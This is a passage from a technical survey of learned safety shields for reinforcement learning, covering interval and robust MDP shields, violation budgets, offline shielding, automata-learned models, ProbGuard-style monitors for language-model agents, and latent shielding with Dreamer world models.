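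With a minimum probability of 1%, the corridor passes this test. All 1,000 steps ended on safe floor, so the lower end for that outcome is 99.6%, and the roughly 0.4% left for any other outcome is below the minimum. The ledge does not pass after 970 safe trips and 30 falls. The lower ends add up to only about 97.8%, so a third outcome could still have a probability of up to 2.2%, and the robot would need nearly 5,000 trips to rule it out. Not knowing the graph also widens every interval, because the union bound must then cover every conceivable transition between two states.

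### Planning for the worst case

An interval MDP gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. It is a special case of a robust MDP, which allows any set of probability distributions for each state and action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues treat a robust MDP as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an imaginary adversary then chooses the probabilities from the permitted set that make a violation most likely.

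The adversary cannot set every bad outcome to its upper end, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. Suppose an action has three outcomes:

- a fall, with a probability between 1% and 4%
- a stumble onto loose ground, with a probability between 5% and 15% and a later risk of 20%
- safe floor, with a probability between 80% and 95% and no later risk

The lower bounds add up to 86%, so the adversary has 14 percentage points to distribute. It gives as much as it can to the worst outcome, then to the next worst. This raises the fall to 4% and the stumble to 15%, and the last percentage point goes to the safe floor. The worst-case risk is 0.04 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0 = 7%. With point estimates of 2%, 10% and 88%, the risk would be 4%. A shield with a 5% limit would therefore permit the action if it used the point estimates, but block it if it used the worst case.

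The robust Bellman operator repeats this calculation across the whole model. It takes a function β, which assigns a provisional risk to each state, and returns a new one:

(*B*β)(*s*) = 1 if *s* is unsafe; otherwise min over *a* of max over μ ∈ 𝒫(*s*, *a*) of Σ μ(*s′*) β(*s′*)

Here 𝒫(*s*, *a*) is the set of distributions the adversary can choose from, and the sum runs over the next states *s′*. The agent picks the action with the lowest worst-case risk. Robust value iteration applies the operator repeatedly to find a β that another application does not increase in any state. The value of β in each state is then an upper bound on the probability of ever violating the specification from that state, if the agent acts as safely as possible and the true probabilities lie within their intervals.

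### A violation budget

The probabilistic shields described earlier let risk accumulate because they apply their limit to each action separately. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this by giving the agent a violation budget for the whole run. The budget starts at the permitted risk *p*, and the shield carries the remainder forward from step to step.

Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to every state that might come next. Each budget must be at least that state's β, or the agent could not be sure of staying within it. The shield permits the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst-case probabilities, is no greater than the current one. If the agent chooses randomly among several actions, it must meet this condition on average across them.

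At the first of two ledges, the robot has a budget of 5%, and the worst-case chance of a fall is 3%. A fall is a violation, so the budget assigned to it must be 100%. The budget *y* for reaching safe floor must therefore satisfy

0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × *y* ≤ 0.05

which gives *y* ≤ 2.06%. At the second ledge, the short path again carries a 3% risk, more than the robot has left. It must take the detour, or choose at random and take the short path at most 69% of the time. If it does the latter, its total risk is exactly 5%.

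This design avoids the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues by requiring the agent to supply a division of its risk budget as well as an action. In their example, two rooms each contain a fatal action, and total risk is limited to 50%. The shield there had no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. The budget shield has this information, because the agent must divide its budget before it enters a room. The agent can assign 100% to the left room and 0% to the right, which permits the fatal action only in the left one.

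In the experiments, however, the program divides the budget instead of the agent. It adds the same margin to the β of every possible next state, capping each result at 100%, and makes that margin as large as the current budget allows. In the two-room example, each room would receive a budget of 50%. The agent could then take the fatal action half the time in either room, but could not always take it in one room and never in the other. This keeps the total risk within the limit but rules out some safe policies that the full shield would permit.

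### What the theorems guarantee

The main safety theorem shows that any policy that complies with the shield keeps the probability of a violation at or below *p*, as long as the true transition probabilities lie within their intervals. A companion result shows that an agent that complies with the shield always has a permitted choice. Both results assume that the worst-case risk from the starting state is at most *p* and that the part of the environment the shield tracks has finitely many states.

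For an unknown environment, the theorem applies only if all the intervals contain the true probabilities. With 95% confidence in the model and a permitted risk of 5% per run, the chance of a violation could therefore be almost 10%. There is a 5% chance that the model is wrong and the shield's guarantee does not hold, plus a risk of up to 5% in the remaining 95% of cases. Failures caused by wrong intervals are also not independent between runs, because the intervals stay wrong until somebody collects more data.

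Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also bound how much less reward the agent earns than the best safe policy. The loss has three sources: β may be higher than the exact worst-case risk, the learned model may differ from the true one, and the comparison policy used in the proof may have to switch to a more cautious one after some number of steps. The third arises only when later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

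This theorem has more requirements than the safety theorem. Rewards must be bounded, and some policy must be safer than the limit by some margin, even in the worst case. If the shield tracks a simplified version of the environment, the history of simplified states and actions must also be enough to reconstruct the full history. Otherwise, a safe policy could rely on details missing from the simplified version.

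The bound is mainly useful for describing what happens as the amount of data grows without limit. Suppose each reward counts for 1% less with every step of delay, the learned probabilities are accurate to within 0.1 percentage points everywhere, and some policy is 2 percentage points safer than the safety limit requires. Even with an exact β, the bound allows a loss of reward equal to about 97% of the largest possible difference in reward between any two policies. Experiments are needed to measure how much reward the agent loses to the shield with a realistic amount of data.

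### Experiments with the robust shield

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in three simulated environments, with two versions of each. In media streaming, the agent chooses between a slow and a fast download to keep a data buffer from running empty. In the colour bomb gridworld, it crosses a 15-by-15 grid to reach coloured goals. In *Pac-Man*, it collects coins while a ghost chases it.

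| Environment | What counts as a violation | Required chance of no violation | States the shield tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | More than 50 fast downloads in 100 steps | 50% | 1,040 |
| Media streaming, alternative | A randomly changing danger level rises above 20 | 50% | 2,222 |
| Colour bomb | Stepping on a bomb | 50% | 225 |
| Colour bomb, timed rule | Not getting two consecutive steps of medical help soon enough after a bomb (the first within 10 steps) | 99% | 4,950 |
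| *Pac-Man* | The ghost catches the agent | 95% | 4,624 |
| Slippery *Pac-Man* | The same, but 10% of moves go astray | 50% | 4,624 |

The researchers compared four shields. One used the true probabilities, one used point estimates, and two used Clopper–Pearson intervals with an overall confidence of 95%. Of those two, one used a known graph and the other used only a minimum transition probability. The three shields without the true probabilities were built from 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action. The researchers trained an agent under each shield and repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

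Both robust shields met the required safety level wherever the researchers could construct them. The point-estimate shield often failed to meet it with small and moderate samples, even though its agents often earned high rewards, for example in *Pac-Man*. With few samples, agents using the robust shields were much safer than required and earned less. As the samples grew, the intervals narrowed and these agents' rewards approached those of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

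With too few samples, sometimes no robust shield existed. In slippery *Pac-Man*, the intervals were at first so wide that no policy could guarantee even a 50% chance of escaping the ghost. The calculation then produces no shield because the starting state doesn't meet the theorem's condition. The version without a known graph also needed a minimum number of samples to establish which transitions exist.

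These results support using intervals rather than point estimates, but each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to check a 99% safety requirement precisely ("Testing a learned shield").

### Where the samples come from

The main objection to this method is that it needs samples for every state and action before it can build the shield. In the colour bomb gridworld, taking 20,000 samples of each of five actions in 225 states requires 22.5 million steps. A physical robot taking one step per second would need 260 days, and somebody would have to return it to each starting square thousands of times. The robot would also have to try the dangerous actions, because steps taken elsewhere don't show how often it slips beside a bomb. In the ledge example, the shield permitted the short path only after 1,000 trips, which included 30 falls.

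Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say the samples can come from a simulator or from earlier use of the system. In their experiments they use a simulator, which has to reproduce only the dynamics that matter for safety. In their *Pac-Man* maze, for example, the shield can ignore the coins, which can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways for each position of the agent and the ghost.

This is reasonable where a good simulator exists, because falls in a simulator do no damage. But the intervals are then for the simulator's transition probabilities, which may differ from the real system's. If the simulator has the wrong friction, 20,000 samples give a narrow interval around the wrong probability, and the 95% confidence level does not account for that error. Records from the real system avoid this problem, but the designer cannot choose what they contain.

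### Shielding from a fixed dataset

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) study offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. The data come from an existing baseline policy, such as a human operator or an older controller.

Safe policy improvement methods look for a policy that very probably earns at least about as much reward as a baseline policy. One of these methods changes the baseline only for actions that appear often enough in the data. But "safe" here refers only to reward, so if the baseline sometimes drives into a wall, the new policy may too.

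Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to build an interval MDP from the dataset. The designer must supply the graph, the unsafe states and a set of target states. For each action, a model checker computes the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if this probability is greater than 1 − θ, where θ is the tolerated risk. It removes all other actions from both the baseline and the improved policy.

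They prove that, with a chosen confidence, every action the shield permits also meets the threshold in the true environment. This guarantee is weaker than the budget shield's because it covers each action separately and doesn't account for the risks the agent has already taken. The program also differs slightly from the proof, since Hoeffding's inequality applies to the raw frequency, but the program centres each interval on a smoothed estimate that includes some imaginary observations of every outcome.

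The experiments used randomly generated MDPs, a boat drifting towards a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a *Pac-Man* maze with about 118,000 states. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times, with a new dataset each time, and recorded the average reward and the average of the ten worst runs. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In *Pac-Man*, the ten worst shielded runs had a higher average reward than the full set of unshielded runs at every dataset size. On the frozen lake with little data, neither kind of policy reached the goal, but the shielded ones stayed out of the holes.

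The guarantee may account for little of this benefit. The theorem assumes that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. If none does, the program falls back on the action with the best worst-case probability and any others close to it. The frozen lake has at most about 770 transitions, and the researchers required 90% confidence in all of them together. An action that appears 100 times in the data then has intervals of about ±22 percentage points. With intervals that wide, few states are likely to have an action that meets the threshold of a guaranteed 80% chance of success. With small datasets, the shield was probably often choosing the least bad action by a cautious estimate, which can still be useful but carries no guarantee.

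The shield also depends on which actions the baseline tried. If an action never appears in the data and the graph allows it to lead to an unsafe state, its worst-case probability of failure is close to one, so the shield will normally block it, even if it is actually safe.

In some environments, the shielded baseline earned less as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues attribute this to keeping θ the same for all dataset sizes. With θ at 20%, a shield with little data blocks an action whose true risk is 15%, because the upper end of the estimated risk interval is far above the threshold. With more data, the interval narrows and the shield permits the action. The wider intervals had provided extra safety with small datasets, so a designer who wants to keep that safety has to lower θ as the data accumulate.

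## Learning a finite model when the states are not given

Counting transitions requires a list of states, and for many systems nobody has one. Suppose a water tank has no level gauge, only an alarm that sounds when the tank is empty or full. Whether it is safe to open the valve depends on the level, which can only be inferred from what has happened so far. Building a shield for this tank therefore requires working out from the records which past situations were the same state.

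*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) introduces dynamic shielding, which learns a finite model from the agent's history during training. The method solves the same kind of safety game as a classical shield, but on the learned model instead of a hand-written abstraction.

### From histories to states

One of their test systems is much like the 100-litre tank described earlier. The shield observes how much water flows in and out at each step, but not the exact level. The only other information it receives is whether the tank is empty, full or in between, and whether the agent has switched the valve too soon.

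A smaller tank shows how the method works. Suppose it starts with 2 litres, opening the valve always adds a litre and closing it always removes one. Reaching 0 or 4 litres is a violation and ends the episode. The agent has completed two episodes:

- open (safe), open (full)
- close (safe), close (empty)

The method first stores these histories as a prefix tree. The root is the start of an episode, each branch is an action with its result, and histories that begin the same way share branches until they differ. For the 100-litre tank, each branch also records the flows.

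The tree can predict only what follows histories it has recorded. If the agent closes the valve and then opens it, the tank is back at 2 litres, but the tree has no record of that history, so it cannot predict that opening the valve twice more will fill the tank. To predict this, the method has to infer that "close, open" leads back to the starting situation.

The established algorithm RPNI (regular positive and negative inference) finds such matches. It goes through the histories from shortest to longest and compares each with the states it has accepted so far. It merges the two, along with everything that follows them, unless doing so would make the same sequence of events produce two different results. A history that matches no accepted state becomes a new state.

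### Why the unmodified algorithm blocks too much

RPNI looks for a small machine, so it merges two histories unless a record contradicts the merge. With little data, it merges histories that should stay separate. After the two episodes above, RPNI correctly keeps "open" separate from the start, because opening the valve was safe at the start but filled the tank the second time. It keeps "close" separate from the start for a similar reason. But it merges "open" with "close", because the agent has only opened the valve after "open" and only closed it after "close", so no record contradicts the merge.

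The tank actually holds 3 litres after "open" and 1 litre after "close". The merged state combines the dangers of both levels, so opening the valve there fills the tank and closing it empties the tank. Both actions at the start lead to this state, so the shield would find no safe action.

Waga and colleagues therefore merge two histories only if the records contain the same continuation, with the same results, after both of them. This continuation must be longer than a threshold, which the program sets to

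min( (longest permitted episode − average episode) / average episode, 5 )

If episodes can last up to 100 steps and average 10, the fraction is 9 and the threshold is 5. If they average 50, the threshold is 1. Episodes usually get longer as the agent improves, so merging becomes easier during training.

Take a threshold of 1 for the small tank. "Open" and "close" have no continuation in common, so they stay separate. In a third episode, the agent closes the valve once and then opens it three times, filling the tank. Now the start and "close, open" share a two-step continuation, in which opening is safe once and then fills the tank. The algorithm merges them, which leaves three states besides the violations:

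| State (true level) | Open | Close |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | Leads to 2 litres | Empties the tank |
| 2 litres | Leads to 3 litres | Leads to 1 litre |
| 3 litres | Fills the tank | Never tried |

The levels appear here only to help the reader, and the machine doesn't contain them. It still correctly predicts that the sequence "close, open, close, close", which the agent has never tried, will empty the tank.

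The last cell of the table causes a second problem. The classical construction permits an action only if the action keeps the agent safe in the model, so it blocks any action without a recorded result. At 3 litres it would block both opening and closing the valve. That state would then count as unsafe, so the shield would also block opening at 2 litres. The agent could only move back and forth between 1 and 2 litres, and it would never discover that closing at 3 litres is safe.

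To avoid this, Waga and colleagues send every untried action to an imaginary state that always counts as safe. The shield then permits closing at 3 litres, and therefore opening at 2. It still blocks opening at 3 litres and closing at 1, because both caused violations in the records. One bad recorded outcome is enough to block an action, even if it was harmless at other times.

The program regularly rebuilds the machine and the shield as new records arrive. Its optimistic assumptions cause some extra violations. In the example, the agent filled the tank twice before the shield could recognise the starting level by another route.

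Waga and colleagues prove that the shield prevents all violations once the learned machine covers everything the real system can do. They argue that training eventually reaches this point if the agent tries every permitted action and episodes are long enough to visit every state. The proof gives no guarantee for any particular amount of data. It also assumes that the agent's action and the environment's observed response together determine what happens next. For example, a robot's slip beside a ledge would have to be recorded as an observed response. Since the machine contains no probabilities, the shield would then block the path beside the ledge after a single fall, however rare falls are.

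### Experiments with dynamic shielding

Waga and colleagues compared their method with unshielded learning and with safe padding, which comes from *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2020). Safe padding also learns a model during training, but it uses the agent's observations as states and never merges them. The agent starts with a rough belief about its own dynamics and can see which nearby states are unsafe. Before acting, it calculates for each possible action the probability of entering an unsafe state within a few steps if it made the worst possible choices afterwards, and it rules out actions for which this probability is too high. In an unfamiliar state it takes only the safest action, and as it revisits that state it considers more actions and looks fewer steps ahead.

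In the original tests, a robot had to cross a bridge on a grid where 15% of moves went in a random direction. It started with a model in which every move succeeded. Safe padding reduced failures from 36.48% of 500 training episodes to none. In *Pac-Man*, failures fell from 52.69% to 10.77% of 20,000 episodes, but the baseline is doubtful because Hasanbeig and colleagues also write that the agent without padding needed 80,000 episodes to win for the first time.

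Waga and colleagues used seven simulated tasks and trained each kind of agent 30 times per task. Dynamic shielding had the fewest training episodes with violations in every task, but the benefit varied. In car racing, it had about 77% fewer such episodes than unshielded learning and 70% fewer than safe padding. In a small grid shared with a randomly moving robot, the number fell by only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623.

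The table shows five of the tasks. Each cell lists the results for unshielded learning, safe padding and dynamic shielding, in that order. The rewards and safety rates are for the best controller from each run, and the times cover both training and testing.

| Task | Mean reward | Test episodes without a violation | Time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 919 / 920 / 922 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 31 / 32 / 101 |
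| Grid with second robot | 0.37 / 0.46 / 0.07 | 80% / 85% / 73% | 3 / 25 / 76 |
| Taxi | −148 / −140 / −93 | 57% / 67% / 100% | 6 / 6 / 10 |
| Pavement robot | 0.93 / 0.90 / 0.67 | 93% / 89% / 89% | 13 / 29 / 107 |
| Car racing | 376 / 509 / 622 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 128 / 278 / 209 |

Most of the extra time goes into searching for merges and working out the permitted actions. The largest increase, about two and a half hours, was in a driving task that took 14 minutes without a shield. Such an increase is acceptable in a simulator that can run overnight.

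Safe padding did badly partly because it treats a state as unsafe if any action there is dangerous, even if the others are harmless. It often found no acceptable action, and the agent then explored as if unprotected. Also, Waga and colleagues were interested in agents without prior knowledge of their dynamics, whereas Hasanbeig and colleagues had designed safe padding for agents with some.

The tasks suited dynamic shielding in that the researchers removed any randomness that the shield could not observe and chose what it did observe. In car racing, the agent learned from images, but the shield received only whether the car was on the road, on the grass or out of the arena, and which way the road curved. The method found the states itself, but it could distinguish them only by facts that the researchers had selected.

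### Learning the probabilities as well

*Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar approach for environments with real randomness. Its learning algorithm, IOALERGIA, also starts from a prefix tree, but it counts how often each branch occurs. It merges two histories if statistical tests find no significant difference in what follows them. Suppose an action made the robot slip 12 times in 100 after one history and 15 times in 100 after another. The difference could easily be chance, so the algorithm could merge the two and estimate the probability of slipping as 27 in 200. Merging histories and estimating probabilities this way throughout the tree produces an MDP, from which a model checker computes a probabilistic shield.

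After the agent trains for 1,000 episodes, the program learns a new MDP from all the records so far and builds a new shield. This cycle repeats 30 times. During training, the program treats an untried action as leaving the agent in its current state, which encourages exploration. For the final shield, it treats an untried action as causing a violation.

The researchers tested this on 24 slippery grids with pits, made from three layouts in eight sizes each. The shield received the terrain of the agent's tile and the directions of any neighbouring pits, and it looked two steps ahead. Because its inputs already included adjacent pits, it mainly had to learn how the agent slips on each terrain.

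Shielding helped in some grids and made little or no difference in others. In the zigzag layout, where the direct route passes close to pits, the shield made no difference in the three smallest grids. In the fourth, shielded agents began reaching the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded ones took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes, but the shielded agents' results varied more between runs. In the layout with slippery shortcuts, shielding had hardly any effect at any size. In the largest grid with walls, all 30 shielded agents learned to reach the goal consistently within about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded learning was still unreliable after 30,000.

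In the three smallest grids with walls, the learned model had slightly more states than the grid had tiles. Different tiles can look the same to the shield, so the algorithm can tell them apart only by how the agent got there, which may produce several states for one tile. In the larger grids, the model was smaller than the environment and shielding helped.

### Markov chains for language-model agents

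Researchers have recently applied the same idea to agents that use a large language model to choose their actions. Such an agent might operate software or carry out household tasks. Its logs are long sequences of text, commands and results, with no obvious list of states.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), previously called Pro2Guard, defines states using yes-or-no questions written by an expert. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The program then counts the transitions between states in earlier logs to build a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without actions. The chain describes how the agent and its environment usually behave together, so it can be used to predict danger but not to determine which other action would be safer.

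Suppose the logs show that a robot with the stove on turns it off 80% of the time and leaves the kitchen the other 20%. Once it has left, it returns half the time and stays away too long the other half. Let *k* be the probability of an eventual violation when the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, and *o* the probability once it has left. Then

*k* = 0.2 × *o*

*o* = 0.5 + 0.5 × *k*

The solution is *k* ≈ 11% and *o* ≈ 56%, so the probability of staying safe is about 89% in the kitchen and 44% outside. ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.7, it would intervene when the robot leaves the kitchen. With θ = 0.9, it would intervene whenever the stove was on, although the robot usually turns it off without trouble.

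Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a driving simulator. ProbGuard predicted the violation in all seven test scenarios. With θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in three scenarios it warned less than a second before the violation, and in one of these only a hundredth of a second before. With θ = 0.5, the false-alarm rate was 75%. With θ = 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds before the violation but raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

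In simulated household tasks, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt so that it could reconsider:

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

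Stopping tasks at random would reduce unsafe outcomes and completed tasks by the same proportion. Stopping at θ = 0.9 was only moderately better than random, reducing unsafe outcomes by 94% and completed tasks by 82%. Warnings did much better, reducing unsafe outcomes by 65% and completed tasks by 20%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the agent's ability to correct itself after a specific warning.

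The evidence for language-model agents is still limited. The household results come from one benchmark and one model, GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models. Wang and colleagues report false alarms only for the driving system, which contains no language model. They also learned each chain from just 30 runs. By their own analysis, the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to estimate the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, so the experiments carry no statistical guarantee.

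Other systems differ mainly in where the records come from and when the model is learned. ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and then leaves it fixed. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) also converts an agent's inputs and outputs into formal events, but it updates the model continuously while the agent runs. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) uses a much larger dataset, a company's records of 251,734 purchasing cases. Its test agent takes the most common next step in each state, or refers the case to a person if the state is flagged. But people and conventional software produced those records, so the records describe how a purchasing process runs rather than how a language model behaves.

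The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that ProbGuard needs earlier runs from the same domain, and that a probabilistic guarantee may not be enough where safety is critical. It suggests using probabilistic predictions for early warnings and blocking actions only when a severe violation is nearly certain. Given the false-alarm rates above, this seems sensible.

### When the states are wrong

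All these methods can fail by treating two different situations as one state. Suppose a robot beside a ledge has a 1% chance of falling when the floor is dry and a 10% chance when it is wet, but the model's states don't include wetness. If 80% of the recorded trips were on dry floor, the learned risk is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

A shield with a 5% limit would permit the path even when the floor is wet. If half the trips had been on wet floor, the learned risk would be 5.5%, and the shield would block the path even when it is dry. The same mistake can make the shield too permissive or too strict, depending on when the data were collected.

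More data from the same mix of conditions would only narrow the interval around 2.8%, which is the average risk and not the risk on any particular day. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that their guarantee covers errors in estimating the chain but not a poor choice of states.

A false danger in the learned model can also make the agent worse at its task. In Waga and colleagues' grid with a second robot, dynamic shielding produced the lowest reward and the lowest safety rate of the three methods. They suggest that the shield generalised too far from past violations and blocked exploration the agent needed.

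How unobserved transitions are handled can cause similar errors. For household tasks, ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation of every transition the expert considers possible. If a state has four possible successors and appears ten times in the logs, a successor that never followed it gets a probability of 1 in 14, or about 7%. If that successor is unsafe, being in the state would be enough to trigger an intervention at any θ above 0.93. For driving, ProbGuard uses the raw frequencies, so a danger that never occurred in 30 runs gets a probability of zero.

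The answers that define a state can be wrong too, for example when a detector fails to notice that a file contains personal data. Suppose a violation occurs exactly when two detectors both fail, and each fails 5% of the time. If their failures are independent, the probability of a violation is 0.25%, but if they always fail on the same files, it is 5%. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) computes upper bounds that hold however such failures are correlated. The method checks an agent against written security policies rather than learning a Markov chain, but a learned chain whose states depend on unreliable detectors has the same problem.

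Adding detail to the states can separate situations that should not have been merged. An expert could add a question about whether the floor is wet, and an algorithm such as IOALERGIA might detect the difference from the data if an earlier slip makes another more likely. But each additional yes-or-no question can double the number of states, so ten questions can produce up to 1,024, and 30 runs would leave most of them with few records or none.

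## Learning a world model from images and simulating ahead

A finite model requires sorting an agent's experience into a manageable number of states, which is rarely practical when the agent observes the world through a camera or screen. An Atari console stores the whole state of a game in 128 bytes of memory, but the agent receives a picture of 210 by 160 coloured pixels. There are far too many possible pictures to list, and a single picture can leave out something important, such as which way a missile is moving.

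A world model is a neural network that compresses observations into an internal (latent) state and predicts how that state will change. It lets a shield run simulations even where nobody has written a simulator. The shield can simulate the proposed action many times and count how many of these simulations, called rollouts, end in a violation.

### How a world model predicts the future

Shields of this kind usually take their world model from Dreamer, a family of reinforcement-learning systems developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues. The latent state in Dreamer has two parts. The memory, *h*, is a list of numbers that summarises what the agent has observed and done so far. The other part, *z*, describes the present moment. The model treats *z* as random, because the past does not fully determine it. After each action, the model goes through four steps:

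1. The recurrent model computes the new memory from the previous latent state and the action: *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁).
2. The transition predictor gives a probability distribution for *z*ₜ from the memory alone, without the new image.
3. The encoder gives a better-informed distribution for *z*ₜ from the memory and the new image together.
4. Several smaller networks, called heads, use *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode has ended.

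Training penalises the heads for wrong predictions. It also penalises any difference between the distributions from the transition predictor and the encoder, so the transition predictor learns to predict the encoder's output before the image arrives.

The model can then run without new images, since a rollout needs the encoder only for its starting state. At each step after that, a policy picks an action, the recurrent model updates the memory, the transition predictor supplies a random *z*, and the heads predict the reward. Because *z* is random, rollouts that begin with the same state and action can turn out differently. The share that goes wrong is an estimate of the action's risk.

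Dreamer also trains its policy on rollouts. It starts from stored observations, simulates 15 steps from each and adjusts the policy to earn more predicted reward. A critic, a network that estimates future reward from a given state, accounts for the reward after the rollout ends. The rollouts are short because each step starts from the predicted result of the step before, so errors build up.

In DreamerV3, the version that Goodall and Belardinelli use, *z* consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. That makes about 10^48 combinations, excluding the memory. No agent could count transitions between so many states, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. It gives a probability for any transition, even one unlike anything in its training data, but no interval to show how uncertain that probability is.

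### Adding safety labels

The standard heads do not predict safety, so He and colleagues add one that classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe. As the agent acts in the real environment, the program stores a safety label with every image, action and reward. They train the new head to match these labels, giving unsafe states three times the weight of safe ones. The shield can then use the head's predictions for simulated states, which have no stored labels.

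AMBS instead has a cost head, whose training target is 0 for states that satisfy the safety formula Ψ and a fixed cost *C* = 10 for states that violate it.

In both designs, the head's errors also change the rest of the model, so the memory and the encoder learn to keep information that helps predict violations, even if it matters little for the image or the reward. He et al. suggest that this may explain why their model's predicted images looked more accurate than those of the other agents' models. The evidence is anecdotal, since they compared the models on a fixed sequence of ten actions.

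### Latent shielding

He and colleagues call their method latent shielding because the shield looks ahead in latent states rather than real ones. Before each action, it does the following:

1. It simulates *N* rollouts of *H* steps. Each begins with the proposed action, and the task policy chooses the later actions, with a little random noise to cover more possibilities.
2. It counts a rollout as unsafe if the new head labels any of its states unsafe.
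3. If the unsafe share exceeds a threshold, it tries other actions until it finds one that passes. If none does, the agent acts at random.

With 20 rollouts and a threshold of 0.15, the shield overrides the agent if four or more rollouts are unsafe. The shield needs few rollouts because they follow the task policy and so skip action sequences the agent is unlikely to take. A designer can convert an unsafe rollout back into images to see what the shield predicted when it intervened.

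The researchers tested the method in two environments. In the grid world, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and must reach black squares while avoiding red ones. The grid either stays the same or changes with every episode. In the cliff-driving task, a car has 20 steps to get as close as possible to a cliff edge without going over. At each step, the controls have a 10% or 50% chance of sticking and repeating the previous command. The agent receives just two numbers, the car's speed and its distance from the edge, so only the grid world tests learning from images.

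He and colleagues compared latent shielding with an unshielded Dreamer agent and with bounded prescience shielding, which looks ahead in the real simulator. The table gives averages over five trained agents. Each cell lists the results for no shield, the latent shield and the simulator-based shield, in that order.

| Environment | Test reward | Violations per test episode | Violations during training |
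|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid | 13,148 / 15,067 / 12,468 | 2.25 / 0.30 / 0 | 2,306 / 1,262 / 0 |
| Changing grid | 6,825 / 8,084 / 1,938 | 33.7 / 4.50 / 0 | 15,309 / 14,018 / 0 |
| Cliff, 10% sticking | 10.76 / 8.57 / 10.50 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 90.0 / 58.2 / 24.0 |
| Cliff, 50% sticking | 6.63 / 8.10 / 7.10 | 0.54 / 0.18 / 0.22 | 157.6 / 91.8 / 80.4 |

In tests, the latent shield reduced violations by about 87% on both kinds of grid. It was much less effective during training, when violations fell by 45% on the fixed grid and by only 8% on changing grids. The 8% drop is small compared with the variation between agents, as the standard deviation for unshielded agents was 4,686. A likely reason is that the model needs more experience to predict unsafe squares in layouts it has not seen, and the agent keeps entering those squares in the meantime.

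The cliff results are also mixed. With 10% sticking, the unshielded agent never went over the edge in tests, and the shielded one earned less reward. With 50% sticking, the shielded agent did best on both test measures, but rewards varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

The shield with access to the real simulator eliminated violations on the grids, even during training, but on changing grids its agent earned less than a quarter of the reward that the latent-shielded agent did. On the road with 50% sticking, the two shields performed similarly, although the simulator-based shield sampled 1,024 futures per step and the latent shield no more than 20. The simulator-based shield was at a disadvantage there because it could choose among only four levels of acceleration.

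These experiments do not isolate the effect of the shield's interventions, because the latent-shielded agent also received a penalty whenever the shield intervened or a violation occurred. The penalty gave its task policy an extra incentive to avoid danger. The experiments also provide little evidence about dangers that develop slowly, because the shield looked only two steps ahead on the grid and six on the road. Goodall and Belardinelli give the horizon of latent shielding as 15 steps, but in these experiments that was the length of the rollouts used to train the policy.

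### The AMBS algorithm

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) extended latent shielding to Atari games. It replaced the search for another action with a learned backup policy and added safety critics, networks that estimate the future safety cost of following a policy from a given state. It also dropped the penalty for interventions and the delay before the shield starts working. This version used DreamerV2, and AMBS is its successor.

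Before each real action, AMBS takes the current latent state and the action *a* that the task policy proposes. The designer has already set the number of rollouts *m*, their length *H*, the safety horizon *T*, the tolerance Δ and an allowance ε for error in the estimated risk. The shield then proceeds as follows:

1. It simulates *m* rollouts of *H* steps. Each begins with *a* and then follows the task policy.
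2. It adds up the predicted cost of each rollout, and the safety critics estimate the cost still to come at its end.
3. It counts a rollout as safe if the total is below γ^(*T* − 1) × *C*, where γ is a discount factor that gives later costs slightly less weight.
4. It permits *a* if the share of safe rollouts is at least 1 − Δ + ε. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

In the published experiments, *H* is 15, *T* is 30, *C* is 10 and γ is 0.997. The limit in step 3 is therefore 10 × 0.997^29, or about 9.17. A violation adds 10 to the total at the first simulated step and about 9.17 at the thirtieth, so if the predictions are right, any rollout with a total below the limit stays safe for all 30 steps.

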